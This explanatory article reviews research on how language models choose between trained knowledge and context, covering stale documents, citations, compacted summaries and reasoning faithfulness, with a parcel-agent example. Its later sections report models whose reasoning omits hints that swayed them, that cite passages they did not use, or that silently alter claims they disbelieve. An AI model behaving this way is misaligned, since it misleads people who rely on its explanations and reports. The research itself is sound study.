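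Long reasoning may add false claims even as it improves the final answer. If a model makes 20 factual statements while reasoning and each has an independent 98% chance of being true, all 20 are true only 67% of the time. The model may discard the false ones before it answers, but if it keeps one, more reasoning gives it more chances to build on the mistake. To check the customer's province, the parcel agent would do better to make one tool call for a current list than to reason from memory for another thousand tokens.

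## Which source does a model follow when two disagree?

Suppose the parcel agent looks up a current list of provinces, and the list puts the customer's town in Ho Chi Minh City while the agent's weights still make Bình Dương the more likely answer. The agent has to write one of them on the label, and it may write Bình Dương even though the list is correct. If the search instead returns an old list, the agent could follow it and drop a new province that it already knew.

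Researchers call a disagreement between sources a knowledge conflict. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these conflicts by where the two claims are.

| Type | Where the claims are | In the parcel case |
|---|---|---|
| Context-memory conflict | One in the weights, one in the context window | The weights favour Bình Dương, and the list gives Ho Chi Minh City |
| Inter-context conflict | Both in the window | An old tool result gives 14 lamps, and a later message corrects it to 4 |
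| Intra-memory conflict | Both in the weights | The model gives the old province to a plain question and the new one when the question has a date |

"Memory" here means the weights, not saved notes. Most experiments deal with conflicts between the weights and the window.

### Stubborn models and obedient ones

Early results seemed to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the right answer and replaced it with a wrong name. Models still gave their trained answer about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer throughout, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

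*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives both figures and attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. If someone changes only the director's name in an article about a film, the rest of the article still fits the real director, which is evidence against the new name. A passage written to fit the false answer doesn't contain this conflicting evidence.

This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata argues it from published results and doesn't test it. The two studies also used models from different years, which could account for part of the gap. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, come closer to testing it. They gave 31 models a false claim such as "The capital of Poland is London", either as one sentence or as a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median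 of 19 percentage points.

The supporting passage was also longer than the false sentence alone. To test whether length explained the effect, the researchers put an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. Pythia 2.8B, an older model, gave the false answer 93% of the time with this filler, up from 29% without it. But the same kind of filler made some newer models less likely to give the false answer, by up to 39 percentage points. Only the supporting passage had a consistent effect, so coherence probably matters, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

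The wording of the question can matter even more. Qwen3-14B's use of memorised capitals changed by 95 points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". Two studies could therefore disagree even if they used identical passages.

### Do three regimes explain the results?

Jeripity Venkata proposes that researchers had been comparing three different regimes, each with its own main influence. When a model receives only a document and a question, its choice of source depends mostly on the document's quality. When it has already given its own answer, its choice depends mostly on how well it knows the fact. When the instructions name the source to use, they matter more than anything else.

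To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and included a one-sentence false answer with each. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
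|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

All five models followed the document every time the instructions told them to use nothing else. Instructions therefore had by far the largest effect on the three commercial models.

After a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to follow a false sentence about a well-known subject than about an obscure one. Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71.7% of the most-viewed. Without an earlier answer, popularity made almost no difference except for Llama, whose rate fell from 94.7% for the least-viewed subjects to 72.0% for the most-viewed. Llama's result counts against the theory, under which document quality should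 matter most when the model hasn't already answered.

The effect of the earlier answer is also less certain because the follow-up message began "New source disagrees", a warning that the plain version didn't have. In another version, a single message quoted the model's earlier answer back to it without the warning, and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the earlier answer has to appear as the model's own turn in the conversation to have an effect, but the missing warning could explain the result just as well.

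Without a document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. Many of the questions therefore created little conflict, and the models sometimes replaced one wrong answer with another.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models held on to better-known facts more firmly, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. The three regimes are a good reason not to compare studies with different set-ups, but we can't yet use them to predict reliably what a particular model will do.

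### What the task requires

A model should follow the document only if the task calls for it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested the same conflicts in tasks that called for different sources. They first found the answers that each of six models gave consistently, then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder had made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the implausible one to a dance party.

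Conflict between a passage and a model's own knowledge reduced accuracy only slightly when the model just had to copy a sentence from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with what the model knew. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with one that contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% with one that contradicted it plausibly. In both tasks, the model sometimes relied on the source it had not been told to use.

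That 33.7% is much higher than the rate for GPT-5.5, which followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Both the models and the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the document was a single unsupported sentence. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so adopting the passage's answer broke the instruction but wasn't necessarily a factual mistake. An instruction may stop a model from adopting an unsupported false claim but not a well-supported alternative.

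In another task, models received two passages that disagreed and had to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible. When Sun and colleagues repeated a passage, the remaining errors tended towards the answer that appeared more often. Repetition could mislead the parcel agent if a search returns five old pages with Bình Dương and one official page with Ho Chi Minh City, because five copies of an old address are no better evidence than one.

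A model that grades other models' answers faces the same conflict, since it has to compare each answer with a reference and ignore its own view. In a check of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other. It rejected one answer because the home remedies were dangerous, even though they matched the passage.

### Real documents that have gone out of date

Invented falsehoods are a poor guide to how often conflicts cause harm in practice, because a document is more likely to be old than fake. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 real reversals of guidance from dated official sources: 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that had for four decades required judges to defer to federal agencies.

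They measured how often an old document makes a model abandon a correct answer:

poisoning rate = answers the document makes wrong ÷ answers that were right without it

The document was a single line with a year and the old recommendation. The table shows the poisoning rate, in percent, for two small models with four versions of the prompt. It covers 53 medical questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen, not all 317 reversals.

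| Wording of the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: the document and its year | 30 | 37 |
| Document labelled "most current" | 34 | 61 |
| Neutral label, with an instruction to follow the document | 66 | 75 |
| "Most current", with the same instruction | 66 | 76 |

Under the neutral label, instructing the models to follow the document made each one get 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. A developer might reasonably add such an instruction to stop a model from relying on outdated information in its weights.

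Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, rates across four Llama and Qwen models ranged from 17% to 91%, and Llama 3.1 70B had both the lowest rate, in software, and the highest, in medicine. GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly without a document. An outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state which wording they used for GPT-5.5, so it's unclear whether the medical figure should be compared with the neutral results or the instructed ones.

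GPT-4o did the marking. Its labels matched the final human labels for 185 of 200 answers, which should ease any worry raised by the results in *Task Matters*.

When Qwen2.5 7B was told to follow the document, an outdated one spoiled 39 of its 51 correct medical answers, but a current one corrected 35 of its 36 unsuccessful ones. Ignoring documents would prevent these corrections too, so the model needs to tell outdated documents from current ones, and it's quite bad at this.

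### Dates and expiry dates

A date seems like the obvious way to tell an old document from a current one. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals for which official sources gave the day the old advice stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice, once with a question date when the advice was still valid and once with a later date. They then computed

gap = share of old answers while valid − share of old answers after expiry

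A model that always switches correctly has a gap of 1, and one that ignores the dates has a gap of 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Ahmed and colleagues take the low scores in the first column as a failure to use dates, but part of the problem is missing information. If a guideline is from 2015 and the question is from 2025, the dates don't show whether the guideline changed in between, so that information has to come from the model's weights. With a stated expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models do almost perfectly.

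For the parcel agent, "valid until 30 June 2025" on the old list of provinces would be much more useful than its publication date. But an old document rarely includes an expiry date, because its writer didn't know when it would become outdated.

Asking a model whether a document is outdated doesn't solve this. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 old medical recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the old document, it still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers.

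Search software can also favour newer documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions supersession

With correct dates, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points. When the dates were wrong, the software never selected the current document. Even a correct date can mislead it, since a web page copied from an old atlas last week has a later date than the official tables of July 2025.

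### Searches and deprecated code

An agent chooses its own searches, so it can introduce a conflict into a task that it would have got right alone. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which searching hurt Qwen3-8B. In the first, the model knew the correct value of an identifier, but it used a different value from a web search in a calculation and got the wrong result. In the second, the search found nothing useful and the model gave no answer, although it had answered correctly without tools.

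An empty search result doesn't contradict the model's answer, but the model withdrew its answer because the search found no support for it. That would be sensible if the answer were a guess. The parcel agent might likewise search for a small commune, find nothing, and report that it can't determine the province, even when its weights contain the right one.

These two cases don't show how often the problem occurs, but the overall scores are consistent with it. Direct access to tools lowered Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, from 44.9% to 39.9%. The same tools raised its score on GAIA, where many tasks need outside information, from 4.8% to 15.2%. The 8B model scored highest on GPQA, 58.6%, in a system where it reasoned first and delegated tool work to other agents. Adding reasoning to that system reduced its tool calls on these questions from 72 to 5. Żywot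 and colleagues attribute such gains to more selective tool use, though the reasoning itself presumably helped too.

Models writing code tend to make the opposite mistake. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights solve Python problems. For each solution, they then told the model that a function or operator it had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models mostly used it again. Naming a replacement didn't help much, because code that used the replacement was less often correct, and the 8B model often used both the old function and the new one.

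Bae and colleagues invented these deprecations, and nobody expects Python to abandon one of its basic operators, so there was some reason not to follow the prompt. A test using real library changes would be more convincing. Still, models' reliance on their training may be especially strong in code. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, outdated documents also did the least damage in software for three of the four models. This reliance makes a model less likely to be misled by an old manual, but also harder to correct with a new one.

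### What happens inside the model

The parallel attention calculations in each layer are called heads. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, identified some heads that mainly retrieve facts from the weights and others that mainly use the context. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work by Li, Chen and Tong in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict, so disabling one kind may not reliably control which source the model follows.

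Other researchers look for a direction, a particular pattern of change in a model's activations. If adding that pattern makes the model follow the context, the direction can steer the choice between sources, but the model may not use it without that intervention.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested both. They told models either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is an unverified rumour that it is. The claim is the same, but the first version gives it more authority. They calculated

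direction = average activations with high authority − average activations with low authority

using prompts in which the claim agreed with the weights, so the direction wouldn't simply reflect which side had won. Adding four times this difference to Qwen2.5-7B's activations made it follow rumours 76% of the time instead of 14%. Subtracting three times the difference from the confident versions cut the rate from 90% to 6%.

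These large changes could push a model into states it never reaches by itself. To find out what the unedited model does, Shih and colleagues measured the position of its activations along the direction for matching prompts, then exchanged the two values. This changed the model's choices using only values it had produced itself. They scored the effect as

gap closure = (rise for rumours + fall for confident claims) ÷ original difference

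The result was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for OLMo, while random directions had almost no effect. A complete exchange would score 200%, because the formula adds two changes, so each swap moved the choice by an average of only 15–34% of the original difference. The models seem to use the direction, but it accounts for less than half of the effect.

A direction learned from one kind of question may have little effect on which source a model follows for another. A direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. In tests on states and countries, a direction could distinguish high from low authority almost perfectly, yet transferring it at any single layer changed the models' choices by less than 4 points. Information that researchers can read from a model may therefore have little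 influence on its answer.

Ahmed and colleagues used a similar exchange to study expiry dates in the two large models. Swapping the activations at the question date transferred almost the whole preference between old and new answers. This is not very surprising at the earliest layer, where the swap is nearly the same as changing the date in the text. Their later tests were more informative, showing that some of the attention heads that carried the effect also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. This suggests that the models use a general ability to compare rather than a separate mechanism for expired evidence. The analysis covers at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model had already switched correctly.

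None of this has yet produced a reliable fix. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to steer the small Qwen model back to its correct answers, they recovered at most 2 of 14 medical answers, no better than steering in random directions.

### Is there a right policy?

Even perfect steering would help only if the developer knew which source should win. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The answers disagreed for 14.1% of questions with GPT-4o and 83.2% with the worst model. (They report an average of 49.8%, but the figures for the seven models average 39.9%.)

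They treat this as a new type of conflict, separate from one between the weights and the context. But a tool's reply normally reaches the model as text in the context window, so the distinction is more about the text's source than how the model reads it.

The table, based on their counts, gives the percentage of questions a model would get right if it always kept its memory answer, always kept its tool answer, or somehow chose correctly whenever one of the two was right.

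| Model | Always memory | Always tools | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 81.4 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.9 | 70.6 | 82.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 54.5 | 26.7 | 60.1 |

Tools are the better default for three of these models and memory for the other two. A "tool answer" includes any mistakes the model makes in calling the tool or reading its reply, and QwQ's tool answers are so poor that it was probably using the tools badly. For the three models that do better with tools, always using them scores within about 3 points of choosing the better source every time. For Qwen2.5 72B, always using tools or always using memory loses more than 8 points. Cheng and colleagues also tried warning models about misinformation and giving them extra retrieved documents, but neither effectively resolved the conflicts.

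A better policy is to start with what the user wants. Someone who asks what a 2010 guideline recommended wants the old answer, even if doctors have since abandoned it. The shopkeeper's rule to wait is an instruction, not a factual claim, so nothing in the weights can refute it.

If the user wants to know what is true now, the model should follow the document when

P(the document is right and still applies) > P(the answer in the weights is right)

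An official list of provinces from after the reform easily passes this test, while an undated travel blog may not. The two probabilities are hard to estimate because neither a model's confidence nor a document's publication date is a reliable guide. A stated period of validity or a link to the document's replacement, if correct, helps in estimating the document's probability.

When neither source is clearly better, the agent can report the disagreement or consult a third source. This is worthwhile mainly before an action that is hard to undo. The parcel agent can put only one province on the label, but it can ask the customer for the current address before it books the courier.

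## Can anyone tell which source a claim came from?

A citation can support a claim without being the source the agent used. If the parcel agent writes "Ho Chi Minh City" on the label and cites the current list of provinces, the list does put the town there, but the agent may have written the new province from its weights and added the citation afterwards.

A cited passage can therefore support a claim without being where the model got it. The shopkeeper can open the list to check whether it agrees with the claim, but this won't show whether the claim came from the list, because the label is the same either way.

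For one parcel, it hardly matters whether the agent read the province from the list or recalled it. A list that agrees with what the model already knew is arguably even better evidence than the list alone. But when the list changes, an agent that reads it will write the new province, while an agent that relies on recall will keep writing the old one and may still cite the list. A hundred correct labels wouldn't have warned the shopkeeper, because both agents would have written the same labels before the change.

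### Changing a value and asking again

One way to test where a claim came from is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with dates and other numbers. They gave six small models 800 questions, each with five retrieved passages, and asked for answers with citations. When a number appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model that now gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its weights.

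share from the weights = answers with the original number ÷ answers that could be traced

For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the altered passages gave the year as 1952. Qwen2.5 7B still wrote 1977, which is correct, and cited three passages. For a question about the first iPhone, the altered passages gave 1967, and the model wrote 1967, which is obviously wrong, but its citation correctly identified the source of the answer.

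The table gives all figures in percent. The last two columns show how often an answer carried a citation.

| Model | Share from the weights | Cited, when from the weights | Cited, when from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

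A citation is therefore no sign that a model used the passage. The share from the weights mostly rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama had a higher share than a Qwen model nearly twice its size.

These rates depend on how far the new number is from the true one. The standard test moved a year by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5 7B's share fell from 8.2% to 4.6% and the 14B model's from 13.3% to 8.5%. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, both rose above 16%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by more than a century, so the smallest shift is probably the best guide to ordinary use. Even then, the passage contradicts the weights, and a model might use a passage that agrees with its weights but resist one that doesn't.

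Qwen2.5 14B often flagged the change. In 140 cases it gave the false number but also stated the number from its weights and disputed the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the share of the model's answers attributed to its weights to 20.0%.

An early version of the test also leaked information because it changed the text of each passage but not the title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Editing the titles as well cut Qwen2.5 7B's share from 18.7% to 8.2%.

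The largest of these models has 14 billion weights, so the rates aren't reliable estimates for current commercial models. The swap requires only the ability to query a model again, so researchers could run it on those models too.

### Why checking the citation doesn't help

Software that verifies citations usually runs an entailment check, in which a second model judges whether the cited passage implies the claim. Abbas and colleagues tested four such checkers, which scored an average of 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

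According to the paper, a model answering from its weights picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This explains ordinary use well. If the weights and the list both give Ho Chi Minh City, the list supports the label, so a perfect checker would approve it.

It doesn't explain the test result. The altered passages contradicted every answer from the weights, yet the main checker rated those answers as slightly better supported than the others. Searching the cited passage for the claimed number would have worked far better. For Qwen2.5 7B, the passage contained that number for none of the 35 answers from the weights, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages. The checkers failed here because they overlooked a wrong number, but in ordinary use there would be no wrong number to find.

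Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages gave a better signal, which scored 0.79 on average. But it mainly detects whether the model can produce the number without the passages. Qwen2.5 7B could do this for 220 of the numbers, yet when the passages changed, its answers followed them in 191 of those cases. Flagging every number the model can produce unaided would therefore mostly flag citations that correctly name the source.

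Whether to flag anyway depends on the costs. If missing a false citation costs c times as much as questioning a sound one, flagging pays only when

share of flags that are right > 1/(1 + c)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and no model did better than 45%. If a miss counts three times as much as a false flag, the threshold is 25%, and flagging would have cut Qwen2.5 14B's weighted error total by about a third. It still wouldn't have helped the 0.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen models.

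Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for signs of provenance inside the model. They gave nine open models 250 short Wikipedia passages, half of which they labelled as part of the training data and half as new. For each passage they ran the model with and without it and computed, at several layers,

shift = (activations with the passage − activations without it) · v

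where v is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier using the shifts separated the two groups with scores of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on how probable the model found the text scored only 0.55 to 0.60, and adding features of the model's output to the classifier made almost no difference.

Yu and colleagues say that this doesn't identify the source of any single answer. A model can have trained on a passage and still take its answer from the copy in its context window. The labels may also be wrong. Llama 3.1 may well have trained on the "new" passages, which date from after February 2018, because its declared cutoff is December 2023. The classifier could partly be detecting a passage's age. Matching the two groups by topic left most of the signal in place, but that doesn't rule out age.

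### Who supplied the word?

A model might be able to report where it got a claim. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested an easy form of this with six Gemma and Llama models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They borrowed the task from human psychology, where "reality monitoring" means the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined.

In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words, such as "bread" and "butter", and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to report whether it had been given the second word or had supplied it.

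When the question followed immediately, every model recognised its own words 100% of the time. Accuracy on given words varied from 47.9% to 100%, partly because some models failed to copy them. In one version of the task, Gemma 3 12B replaced the given word in 63.2% of trials. If it writes "jam" where the pair had "butter", it is unclear who supplied the word.

In a second experiment, models completed 10 or 20 pairs before the questions about sources began. Average accuracy was 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for words they were given. These averages include both runs in which the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and runs in which they didn't.

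| Condition after the delay | Own words recognised | Given words recognised | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models had little ability to tell the sources apart. They seemed better at recognizing given words mostly because they tended to answer "given". Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the rest. Feedback made Gemma 3 12B worse than guessing, because it began to reverse the two answers. After the delay, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

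It is odd that a delay would cause failures, since a conversation's history normally stays in the context window with a label on each message, and an ordinary program could have looked up every word there. Some words may have dropped out, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, and a conversation of 40 exchanges might have exceeded it. If everything did fit, the models failed to use answers that were still in the window.

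Single words are also an unusual test because their content gives no clue to who wrote them. The parcel agent has more clues. But if it calculates a delivery date of 11 March and sees that date again twenty turns later, it could mistake its own estimate for something the shopkeeper told it.

### When a plan enters the summary as a fact

Compaction replaces the history with a summary, which removes even the source labels. The shopkeeper's words, the database results and the agent's own plans then appear together in one text by one writer.

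Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent software uses to request summaries. Of these, 21 contain a request for decisions or next steps, which encourages the model to reason as well as record. They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt while working on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. Another model, Jev, judged whether each entry in the summaries contained anything from a tool's output or the previous summary.

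| Section of the summary | Entries | Without such a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The true share of open tasks without a source is lower than 67.7%, because Jev recognised only 64.2% of the sourced entries in a checked sample of decisions and open tasks. Min and Chen don't count the user's instruction as a source, because the agent can still read it after compaction. An entry that correctly repeats the user's request therefore counts as unsupported, which probably accounts for many of the unsupported entries in the last row.

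Some entries did change what the user had asked for. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked about.

Min and Chen traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of the 35 runs that remained after they excluded a faulty task, that action carried out an entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs, 3 contradicted them and 4 had support. Language models did the tracing, but two independent rounds agreed on whether each failing action followed an entry.

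Failed runs alone can't prove that the unsupported entries caused the failures. After compaction, an agent normally does what its summary lists next, so most of its actions may follow an entry whether they turn out well or badly. The same count for the successful runs would show whether 29 out of 35 is high. Successful runs also contained unsupported entries, and most such entries are harmless. In the checked sample, 90.6% of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of supported ones. The 35 runs also aren't independent, since nine came from variants of a single task.

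Removing the entries and running the agent again is better evidence. Min and Chen built a filter for this:

1. The model writes its summary as usual, and software splits it into entries.
2. The software searches the recent tool outputs for passages relevant to each entry.
3. Jev estimates the probability that the entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary.
4. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest word for word.

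The model generates new unsupported plans at every compaction. Each summary contains about four unsupported decisions and tasks, even though only about a fifth of them carry over from one summary to the next.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Filtered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
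| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The gains over ordinary summaries range from 2.1 percentage points (two tasks out of 95) to 8.9 (15 out of 168). Average success over single attempts rose by less, but with MiniMax-M3 on OfficeBench it fell by one point.

Shorter summaries alone are unlikely to explain the improvement. When the model that wrote the summaries also judged them, it deleted a similar share of entries, but results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings. Still, the failure counts overstate the link to unsupported entries. With GPT-5.6 Luna, ten AppWorld tasks went from at least two failures to three successes, but Min and Chen could trace the original failures to an unsupported entry in only four of them. In one of these, a user wanted a copy of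 yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into an instruction to leave out the line about meditation. Two runs failed as a result, but a third succeeded with the same entry.

In its current form, the filter would be risky for the parcel agent. It would delete "book the courier for Tuesday", which is the agent's own assumption, but it could also delete the shopkeeper's rule to wait if she gave it in a later message, because no tool produced that rule. Min and Chen tested only tasks with a single instruction that stays visible, and they acknowledge that in longer conversations the filter would need to treat the user's messages as a source.

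### Does written reasoning name the source?

If the agent wrote "the list gives Ho Chi Minh City" before answering, a reader would naturally conclude that it used the list. Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. The usual test for this is to introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a clean version of this test. Researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer and keep the cases where the model switches to it. Then

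acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint ÷ all switched answers

Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign of honesty.

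Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged hints about consistency less often (35.5%) than hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%).

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. The rates are also uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

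A hint is a piece of context, so these experiments don't test whether reasoning admits to using the weights. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, come closer. They asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which the models would believe in one version and reject in the other. A summary should report both claims as written. They measured

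gap = faithful summaries of believed claims − faithful summaries of rejected claims

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 32.3 percentage points and reported rejected claims faithfully 66.7% of the time. Some of its failures were refusals, which readers could not mistake for summaries. Other models sometimes wrote the opposite of what the document said, with no sign that they had changed it.

When the prompt asked for reasoning first, Claude often argued that the document was misinformation, so a reader could see that it was judging the claim against its own beliefs. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the structure or style of the summary while changing the claim without saying so, which gave a reader no reason to suspect that the change came from the model's weights. Both models reasoned because the prompt told them to, and models trained to reason might do better.

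Even a high acknowledgement rate wouldn't show that the written reasoning explains the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model can mention the hint and still leave out other causes, or write steps that had no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. The parcel agent probably needs to write out its count of working days, so that part is likely to reflect how it got the date. It can produce a province without any reasoning, so a sentence about the list may have had no effect on which province it gave.

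Buyers can't easily look up how a given model does on these tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of them, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they report the tests they do run.

### A procedure for finding the source

The most dependable way to trace a claim is to change one source at a time and ask the model again. A developer should do this on a copy of the task, with the courier's booking system disconnected.

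An investigator can first run the task unchanged several times to see how much the answer varies by itself, then search the history and the tool log for the disputed value. If the agent attributes the value to a tool and no tool returned it, the agent invented the result and the investigation can stop. If the value does appear, the investigator can list every place it appears, including titles, file names, earlier answers and summaries, and then test each possible source.

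| Source | What to change | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Remove every document, tool result and note that contains the value | If the value still appears, the model can recall it, but it may not have done so in the original run |
| Context | Put a different, plausible value in the message or document | If the answer follows, the model was using that text |
| Tool observation | Have the tool return a different value | If the answer doesn't follow, look for an older copy in the window |
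| Scratch reasoning or a summary | Delete the line or entry and continue from the same point | If the error disappears in repeated runs, the entry contributed to it |

Commercial services may not let a developer make the last change to scratch reasoning without also dropping other reasoning. An open-weight model gives the developer more control, but the result may not hold for a different model.

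For each change, compute

dependence = share of runs with the original value before the change − share after it

Suppose the agent writes Ho Chi Minh City in all 10 runs with the original list. The developer then changes the list to name Đồng Nai, a neighbouring province, and the agent writes Ho Chi Minh City in only 2 of 10 runs. The dependence is 80 percentage points, so the list determines most of the labels. If the agent still wrote Ho Chi Minh City every time, either the weights would be overriding the list or the original province's name would still be somewhere else in the context window.

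The stock count is easier to trace, because the weights can't contain this morning's figure. If the database now returns 11 and the agent still reports 14, the agent either took the old number from its context or guessed it.

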